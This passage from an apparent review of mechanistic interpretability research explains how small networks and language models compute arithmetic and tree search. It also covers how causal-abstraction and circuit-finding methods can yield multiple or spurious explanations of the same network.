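A model can also gain depth by feeding one of its internal vectors back in as the next input, instead of a written token. Each round adds a full pass to its opaque serial depth. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) examined a three-layer transformer that runs six of these silent rounds before it answers. During training, the same model also learned to write out its steps, and the silent version learned to match the internal vectors that the written version had just before the answer.

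The task was a calculation that starts with s₁ = x₁ and continues with

s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the results are 3, then 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and then 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which leaves 42.

With two steps like these, the logit lens could read the intermediate result, here 13, in all six silent rounds. The last input, 7, went directly to the position where the model gives its answer. To test whether the model used the intermediate result, Liang and Pan changed the second input and then restored activations from the original run. Restoring them just before the first silent round brought accuracy back to 100%, but restoring them in the later rounds had no effect, even though the result was readable there too.

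With three steps, both intermediate results were readable. With four or more, only the last one or two were. Liang and Pan attribute this to multiplication mod 50, which can erase information. If an input is 25, for instance, the next result is 1 when the previous one was even and 26 when it was odd. Nothing else about the earlier inputs matters, so the model often needs only a partial calculation near the end. If the modulus is a prime number, such as 53, multiplying by any number except zero keeps all the possible results distinct, so all the earlier inputs matter. In tests with prime moduli, accuracy fell and most intermediate results were no longer readable.

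A model may account for every step even if the intermediate results are missing, because it could combine the operations first. For example, "multiply by 4 and add 1" followed by "multiply by 7 and add 1" is the same as "multiply by 28 and add 8". Working modulo 50, the model would then get from 3 to 42 without producing 13, and it could combine many pairs of steps in parallel. But this method also works with prime moduli, where the model did worse, so Liang and Pan's explanation seems more likely for this small network.

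## Small networks whose algorithm has been worked out

Researchers can test an explanation of a small network much more strictly than an explanation of a language model. A network that adds two numbers from 0 to 112, for example, has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run all of them. The network is also small enough that they can try to explain what every weight does. With a language model, they can test only a tiny sample of the possible prompts.

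### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock except that the count starts again at 113 instead of 12. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and soon memorised them. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

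The algorithm they found is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. It has three steps:

1. **Numbers become angles.** Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, measured clockwise from the top. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are the height of the point on the clock face and its distance to the right. This makes 9 the vector (0, −1) and 5 the vector (−0.87, 0.5).
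2. **Trigonometric identities add the angles.** The cosine of the sum is cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine is sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, or 2 o'clock.
3. **The output compares angles.** The score for each possible answer c is cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

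The network never has to subtract 12, because 420° and 60° are the same point on the circle.

The right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours here, and with 113 numbers on one circle the margin would be 0.0015. The network gets a larger margin by using several circles with different spacings. Suppose a second clock moves 150° per hour instead of 30°. On this clock, 3 is far from 2 and scores −0.87. When the scores from both clocks are added, the right answer, 2, has a total score of 2, and no other answer scores more than 1.

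The real network uses five circles. Each number is 14/113 of a full turn past the previous one on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn on the other four. A sum of five cosines, one for each circle's frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores for every possible answer to every pair of numbers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, but removing everything else reduced the prediction error by 70%.

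The neurons fit this account too. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula that involved only one frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values left the network's accuracy unchanged. Ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle, encoded the sum, and removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

Each number is represented by a pattern over hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron stands for a number such as 9. A typical neuron responds to many numbers, its activation rising and falling repeatedly as the input number increases. The algorithm still gives the right sum for every pair, so a distributed code doesn't have to mean approximate computation. The network also treats numbers somewhat as symbols, since adding 5 is the same rotation whatever the other number is, even in pairs it never saw. But it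 couldn't add a number that was entirely absent from training, because it would have no angle for that number.

The explanation also helped account for the delay. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each point in training if it could use only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve long before accuracy on new pairs, which jumped suddenly later, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

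### Clocks and pizzas

A network can also put the numbers on circles but add them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one transformer with normal attention and another whose attention gave both numbers the same fixed weight. Both learned to add modulo 59 perfectly using circles. The network with normal attention used the algorithm just described, which they call the clock, while the other used one they call the pizza, because it works with slices of the inside of the circle.

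The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs together. The pizza starts by averaging them, which is much easier for a network. For 9 + 5, the average of (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, −0.25). This point is in the direction of 7 o'clock, which is half of 14, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values. If the average is (x, y), then

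|x| − |y| = 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18

(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = (0.68 − 0.18) / 1.41 = 0.35

The point (0.18, 0.35) is at about 63°, and the nearest hour is 2. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The trained network used a more complicated combination, but the principle was the same.

The pizza algorithm fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The average of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the average of 9 and 3, so the network can't distinguish 10 + 4 from 9 + 3. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produce a weak signal. Other circles compensate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three. The clock network needed only three circles for perfect accuracy.

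Researchers can use this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. The right answer's score depends on the difference between the two inputs in the pizza algorithm, but shouldn't in the clock. Zhong and colleagues grouped input pairs by their difference, measured how much the right answer's score varied within each group, and divided the average by the variation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the score depends only on the difference and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. They also measured how similarly small changes to each of the two input vectors affected the scores. The effects should be the same if the network begins by averaging the vectors. The similarity was 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock network.

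A good fit to the outputs is weaker evidence. When the researchers isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, but the clock formula still explained about 75%, so anyone who tested only the clock formula might have accepted it for the wrong network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same problem on artificial data, where functions designed for either algorithm explain 81% of the variance in the other's scores.

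Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the network could rely on attention. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with more learned the clock algorithm, though some may have combined the two. Many learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' criterion for arranging the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the study does not establish how these networks add.

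The clock seems useful beyond addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to multiplication. A discrete logarithm turns a product into a sum, as ordinary logarithms do. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

### Climbing a tree

Modular addition takes too few steps to reveal much about longer chains of reasoning. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a task with more steps. They trained a six-layer transformer to write out the path from the root of a branching tree to a chosen endpoint, given the links of the 16-node tree in shuffled order. The transformer wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

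Going down the tree, the network has to choose between branches without knowing which one leads to the goal. Going up is easier because every node has only one parent. Suppose the links are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 5→8 and 5→9, and the goal is 8. The first layer copies the start of each link to the position of its end, so the position for 8 in the link 5→8 now holds both numbers. It also copies the goal to the last position. Each later layer then finds the link that ends at the current node and copies the node it starts from:

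| Layer | Copied to the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8, the goal |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, the root |

The network has now computed that the path from 1 goes through 2. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that do this "deduction heads". They work like induction heads in reverse, copying the item before a match instead of the item after it.

To test this explanation, the researchers used causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If the explanation is right, the layer-3 head's output matters only because it identifies the node two levels above the goal. Replacing it with the same head's output for a different tree that has the same node in that place should therefore make no difference. When the researchers did this, the network kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five links. Ordinary patching can show that an activation matters, but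 this test also shows that the network's performance doesn't depend on the details the explanation leaves out.

With six layers, the network can climb only five levels this way. For longer paths, it also starts climbing from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and then joins them to the path from the goal. A probe could read the partial paths at those positions after the fourth layer. Patching the positions had no effect when the goal was up to four links away, hardly any at five, and a clear effect on longer paths.

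As a shortcut, the last two layers also raise the score of any child of the current node that has children of its own, since an endpoint can't lead any further. This improves the network's guesses when the search hasn't reached far enough.

This is some of the best evidence that a transformer can compute in ordered steps, because each layer's result is known and the next layer uses it. The analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, although similar mechanisms appeared with other orders. The input also used different tokens for a node depending on whether it started or ended a link, which probably made the task easier. Not all networks use one layer per link, since another six-layer network learned to merge sets of reachable nodes and could search 20 steps ahead. A network that writes out each node needs far fewer layers, and *Multi-head Transformers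 Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a single layer can learn to climb a tree this way.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else, so they might do it quite differently from small networks. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rough rules, rather than a single algorithm.

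They first found the attention heads and MLPs that matter for arithmetic, which accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. Many responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Such rules can combine to give an exact answer. If one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results from 140 to 165, and a third supports results that end in 8, only 158 gets support from all three.

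The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They say accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons don't respond to all the problems their rule should cover, and because several rules support each answer. The labels are approximate, since a match required only more than 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron most strongly and those the rule covers.

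Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models use a form of the clock. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and described the vector for each number a by

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This representation combines a straight line with four circles, so the numbers lie along a kind of helix. On the circle with T = 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point. The line and the circle with T = 100 give a number's approximate size.

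To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on one sum and patched in the vector for a number from another. Patching in the real vector raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34 points, compared with 7.21 for the fitted helix and 3.09 for a fit based on powers of the number. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

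In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. But they couldn't isolate the multiplication that the clock requires, and they note that Nanda and colleagues hadn't isolated it in the small network either.

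The 91% and the 75% aren't comparable, because the first is the share of important neurons that match some rule and the second is how much performance remains when waves replace the neurons' inputs. Both methods are also quite flexible. Each neuron's wave has 27 adjustable numbers, and the researchers who proposed the rules chose the rule types after looking at the neurons.

The two accounts overlap a great deal. A neuron that tracks the sum's position on the circle with T = 10 responds to sums with a particular last digit, which is also a rule in the other account. Nikankin and colleagues consider such circular features only part of the explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once. So the models may well store numbers on circles and have many neurons that each apply a rough rule to those positions.

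The accounts disagree about the order of the steps. In the trigonometric account, the model first represents the whole sum, and later layers read the answer from it. In the rules account, most rules raise the scores of answers separately, though some prepare information for later layers. Switching off the circle for last digits in the layers between the two stages could help show which account is right. If later layers depend on the circle, the model should get the last digit of almost every sum wrong, but separate rules would still get part of the answer from their own inputs.

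*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B solves problems much like the clock problem in ordered steps. The model adds hours, days and months with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers, then converts the result. To find the time five hours after nine o'clock, it would therefore get 14 first and then 2, whereas the small network can go straight to 2. The mechanism depends on circular features, and the study isolated 28 neurons that write to them.

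### Models trained with few connections

Researchers can train a language model to be easier to understand instead of searching for an algorithm in a normal one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

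The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

A circuit with only nine connections determines whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second. The circuit is a clear example of concept neurons taking part in a step-by-step computation. Like induction heads, it uses separate information to determine where to attend and what to copy.

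A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. Long lists should therefore cause errors, because the extra tokens lower the average. If the threshold were 0.15, for example, a nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens would be above it, at 0.2, but with 40 tokens the average would be only 0.05, and the model should treat the list as if it weren't nested. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this mistake, including in ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation thus predicted errors on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find it.

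The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that can compete with the best ordinary ones. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones and translated between their activations. Changing the sparse model's activations for the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's prediction, though these results are preliminary.

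A small circuit can also misrepresent the model it comes from. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, but then ran the search on a nonsense task. After sentences such as "when Leo ran", the circuit had to predict "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate, though the model had no reason to learn this rule. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 units.

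In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model usually got these sentences right. The circuits apparently picked the opposite of the second person's gender. By removing parts of the model, the search can therefore create a rule that the full model doesn't use. Drori set the removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful to the model. The criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training itself.

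Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe what those passages had in common. A description passed if restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. On text not used to write the descriptions, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model had descriptions that passed reliably. For two models trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to understand, but most nonzero weights still have no short description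 that passes the test.

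## When several explanations fit the same network

A search for small circuits in a sparse model can find a circuit for a rule that the model had no reason to learn. The same problem arises well beyond sparse models, because two different explanations of the same network can both pass the standard tests.

### Matching a network to a program

Causal abstraction gives an exact meaning to the claim that a program explains a network. Roughly, this holds if changing a variable in the program and changing the matching activations in the network always lead to the same output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits. A program could compute the total as (a + b) + c, with the partial sum a + b as a variable. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher picks the activations that might hold the partial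 sum and swaps them between two runs.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 in the first run and 4, 5, 6 in the second. The program outputs 6 in the first run. If we replace its partial sum with the one from the second run (4 + 5 = 9), it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12 when the researcher copies the chosen activations from the second run into the first. An output of 15 would suggest that these activations already hold the total, and an output of 9 would suggest that they hold only a or only b. If the output stays at 6, the network probably doesn't use these activations.

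A single result of 12 is weak evidence, though. A program that computes a + (b + c) would also output 12 after a swap of its own partial sum, because 1 + 11 = 12. With digits from 0 to 9, the two programs' predictions match for 6.7% of all pairs of inputs. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the share of swaps on which the network and the program agree. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this measure as interchange intervention accuracy.

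A network can pass this test for every pair of inputs without ever computing a partial sum. Suppose it keeps a and b in two separate neurons and adds all three numbers at the end. Copying both neurons still gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Copying only one would reveal that a and b are stored separately, because the output would be 9, whereas a real partial sum has no separate part for a that could be copied.

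*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports perfect matches for two relations, whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "animal"). Closer analysis showed that the activations for entailment broke down into parts that represented the identity of the words. The activations for equality did not break down this way, so they are much better evidence of an abstract variable.

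Both matches came from distributed alignment search, a method for variables that are spread over many neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a different set of coordinates. A reversible map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of these between runs, and the inverse map converts the result back. Training adjusts the map so that the network matches the program as often as possible. The map is usually a rotation, so each variable occupies a linear subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses a rotation when it applies the method to the language model Alpaca.

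A network can fail the basic swapping test. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". One network, based on BERT, was right 88% of the time and partly matched a program that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The other, an older design, was right 46% of the time and showed no such match.

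### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

A match would be more convincing if no other program or circuit could achieve it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this with networks small enough for them to list the alternatives. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when its two inputs differ.

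They first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two programs for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the programs' variables when their values were swapped. Both programs matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

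One reason for the large numbers is that an activation can take several values, while a logic gate is only on or off. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the inputs 00, 0.4 for 01, 0.5 for 10 and 1 for 11. Its meaning then depends on where we put the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Inputs that count as "on" | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 01, 10, 11 | OR |
| 0.45 | 10, 11 | The first input |
| 0.75 | 11 | AND |

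Often, more than one interpretation of a neuron remains possible because the later neurons can be consistent with each of them. Some interpretations differ only for combinations of values that never occur. For example, "not P" and "Q and not P" give different results only when P and Q are both false. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, no input makes both false, so both interpretations fit the output neuron. Forcing both earlier neurons off would distinguish the two interpretations.

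The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. In another part of the same example, four of 56 programs for XOR passed the swapping test. One computes "OR, and not AND". Another computes "neither AND nor NOR" and uses the same pairs of neurons, with on and off reversed. Most people would call these the same explanation written in two ways. A third program differs more, because it adds a neuron in the second hidden layer that already holds the answer.

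Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between programs and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. These layers had at most three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about large models, where nobody can list all the circuits.

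A network may contain two circuits that each compute XOR when tested alone, even if the full network relies on only one of them. Removing each circuit in turn and testing what remains can help show which one the network relies on, though backup circuits can hide the effect by taking over. This is a better approach than choosing the smallest circuit, since one fewer neuron is a poor reason to prefer a completely different explanation.

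Méloux and colleagues also consider whether we need a single explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different quantities but predict the same experimental results. This comparison suits programs that differ only in notation, but it is less helpful for circuits made of different neurons, because those circuits imply different results when a researcher changes the neurons.

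### Maps that do the network's work

Even more explanations are possible if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that such maps can match any network to any program for the same task, under a few assumptions.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, a and b, each of which is 1 or −1, and the next layer multiplies them. A researcher claims that the first of these layers already holds the product. This is false, because the layer only holds copies of the inputs. But consider the map

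(a, b) → (a · b, b)

The map is reversible because dividing the first number by b gives a. Suppose one run has the inputs (1, −1), which the map turns into (−1, −1), and a second run has the inputs (−1, −1), which it turns into (1, −1). Copying the first mapped coordinate from the second run into the first gives (1, −1). Converting this back gives a = 1 / −1 = −1 and b = −1. The next layer then multiplies −1 by −1 and outputs 1, as the researcher predicted.

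This works for every pair of inputs, so the false claim gets a perfect score. The map does the multiplication that the researcher attributes to the layer. No rotation could pass the same test by swapping one coordinate, because a rotation can only form weighted sums of a and b.

The general proof uses the same idea. If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activations and look up the value of any variable. After the swap, the inverse map must produce activations that make the rest of the network give the program's answer. The proof assumes that such activations exist in every layer and that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the program's steps. It also assumes that the network already solves the task, so it doesn't cover untrained networks.

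In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed explanation was a program with one variable, which records whether the two people appear in the same order both times. When a small neural network was used to map the model to the program, the program perfectly matched models of every size with random weights. It also matched the two smallest models after training, although less well, even though they never learned the task.

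The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match both before and after this point, so its score contained almost no information about what the model had learned. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training.

In practice, complicated maps don't match every program. In a separate task about whether pairs of objects are equal, Sutter and colleagues tried a program whose variable was the first object. With every kind of map, agreement stayed around 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer. They suspect their map was too small for this variable.

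### Linearity as an assumption

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can do much less of the computation themselves, so a good match is better evidence about the network. This restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks seem to store some concepts in other ways.

Assuming that the map is linear can change the conclusion. In the task with pairs of objects, linear maps matched the program well in the first two layers and much less well in the third. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer holds the comparisons in the third layer. Non-linear maps matched well in all three layers, but that could mean that the comparisons are still present in another form or that the map computes them again. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.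 They find it natural to trust the linear result more in the Pythia experiment, because it follows the model's learning, but admit they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may add something that isn't in the model.

The strongest reply to the theorem is that it proves only that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data and apply it to new cases. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names. The maps worked on new sentences with those names, but agreement was low on sentences with different names. A real variable for the order of the names should work with any names, so an ordinary test set with familiar names isn't strict enough. Working with any items is also one of the standard marks of a symbol, and the ABA and ABB probes in Llama passed a similar test.

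Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues gave a more practical reply in the dispute over dormant paths, arguing that an explanation is useful if it lets us predict and control a model. That may be enough for someone who wants to change a model's answer, but it isn't enough to decide whether the model computes an intermediate result. The map in the multiplication example correctly predicts the effect of every swap but is wrong about whether the model computes an intermediate result.

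Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier. A complicated probe can compute a property that the network never represents, and a simple one can miss a property that is there. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 also measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and others proposed reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled that debate.

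### Symbolic interactions

Quanshi Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University look for symbols by masking parts of an input and recording how the output changes, without examining the network's activations. They then divide the output into contributions from different combinations of parts. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, give the example of "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner. They call such a combination an interaction concept.

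Write v(T) for the network's output when only the words in the set T are visible. The contribution of a combination S is

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where |S| is the number of words in S. Suppose the output for "beginner" is 0 with both words masked, 1 with only "green" visible, 1 with only "hand" visible and 5 with both. Each word contributes 1 by itself, and the combination contributes 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. The three terms add up to the full output of 5.

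The terms would add up whatever the network did. If the four outputs were 0, 7, −2 and 4, the terms would be 7, −2 and −1, which add up to 4. The formula only rewrites one list of numbers as another, so a perfect sum is not a finding. Li and Zhang acknowledge this and ask whether only a few of the terms matter (sparsity) and whether the same ones matter for different inputs and different networks (transfer).

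Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, measured sparsity in three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They chose ten words from each of 1,000 sentences, which gives 1,024 possible combinations per sentence. On average, only about 30 to 50 of these had a contribution larger than 5% of the largest one. This sparsity wouldn't happen by chance. If each masked output had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the ten-word term would have a standard deviation of 32, because it combines 1,024 outputs.

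Ren and colleagues also proved that the terms must be sparse if very large combinations contribute nothing, the output rises on average as more of the input becomes visible, and the output does not collapse when parts of the input are masked. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the condition about rising outputs.

To test transfer, Li and Zhang used smaller networks that classify images, tables of data and 3D shapes. A list of 30 to 100 combinations usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the important ones for any input in the same category. Two networks trained on the same task shared between 50% and 95% of their important combinations, and the strongest ones were shared most often. Random sets of the same size usually overlapped by less than 5%. Transfer between inputs was lower in networks trained on wrong labels or noisy data.

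These regularities are real, but it is harder to say that they show symbols. The formula favours rules of the form "this and this and this". The rule "output 1 if at least one of ten words is visible" is also simple, but the formula turns it into 1,023 terms of equal size. A network that checks whether a list contains an odd number of 1s doesn't have sparse terms either, although a very short program can do this. Ren and colleagues list both cases as exceptions. A sparse result therefore depends partly on the choice of formula.

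The terms also depend only on a network's outputs, so the method can't show whether a concept is localised or whether steps happen in order. A giant table of answers would have the same terms as a network that reaches those answers by reasoning. Two networks with the same outputs would have the same terms even if one added by the clock method and the other by the pizza method. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task, not to the network's architecture. The combination of "green" and "hand" isn't a symbol in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because it has no slot that another word could fill.

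Two accurate networks give similar outputs, so it isn't surprising that they share many terms. Random sets of combinations are an easy baseline to beat. A more informative baseline would be a program that classifies each input by finding the most similar training examples. If this program's terms were equally sparse and the networks shared them, these properties would not be evidence of anything symbolic. Li and Zhang say it is still hard to call these interactions an essential explanation of a network, partly because they can't yet separate memorisation from reasoning.

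### Tests for telling structure from redescription

Suppose a researcher claims that a layer of a language model holds a variable for the state when the model answers questions about state capitals. The researcher reports 90% agreement between the model and a program that has this variable. Four further tests would help show whether the variable is in the model or is an artifact of the analysis.

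The first control repeats the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights, as with the random baselines for autoencoders. If the copy reaches 85%, most of the result comes from the search method rather than from what the model learned. A second control keeps the trained model but assigns each city to a random state in the program. A high score there would mean the map can memorise arbitrary facts about cities.

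The map should also work on inputs that differ from its training data in the way that matters for the claim. The researcher should leave out whole states, fit the map on the rest, and test whether swapping in an unseen state changes the answer to that state's capital, rather than only trying new questions about familiar cities. Ideally, the explanation should also predict something unexpected, such as a type of question the model will get wrong.

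Limiting the map's complexity matters even if the map is linear. A single direction in a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 adjustable numbers, enough to overfit a few hundred examples. The researcher should report how agreement rises with the size of the map, for both the trained model and the random copy, rather than a single score. A large gap between the trained model and the random copy is good evidence for the variable if the map is small. If the gap appears only with a large map, it is less clear how much of the program the map itself computes.

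Finally, researchers should test the explanation against a rival with the same number of variables and the same freedom to fit a map. Testing one explanation alone can be misleading, as when the clock formula fitted a pizza network fairly well. For the question about capitals, the rival could be a program that goes directly from the city to the capital. A transcoder that skips steps would also suggest this program.

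Researchers should then test the two explanations on inputs where their predictions differ. In the network that adds three digits, changing the 6 to a 9 distinguishes (a + b) + c from a + (b + c), because the first still predicts 12 and the second now predicts 15.
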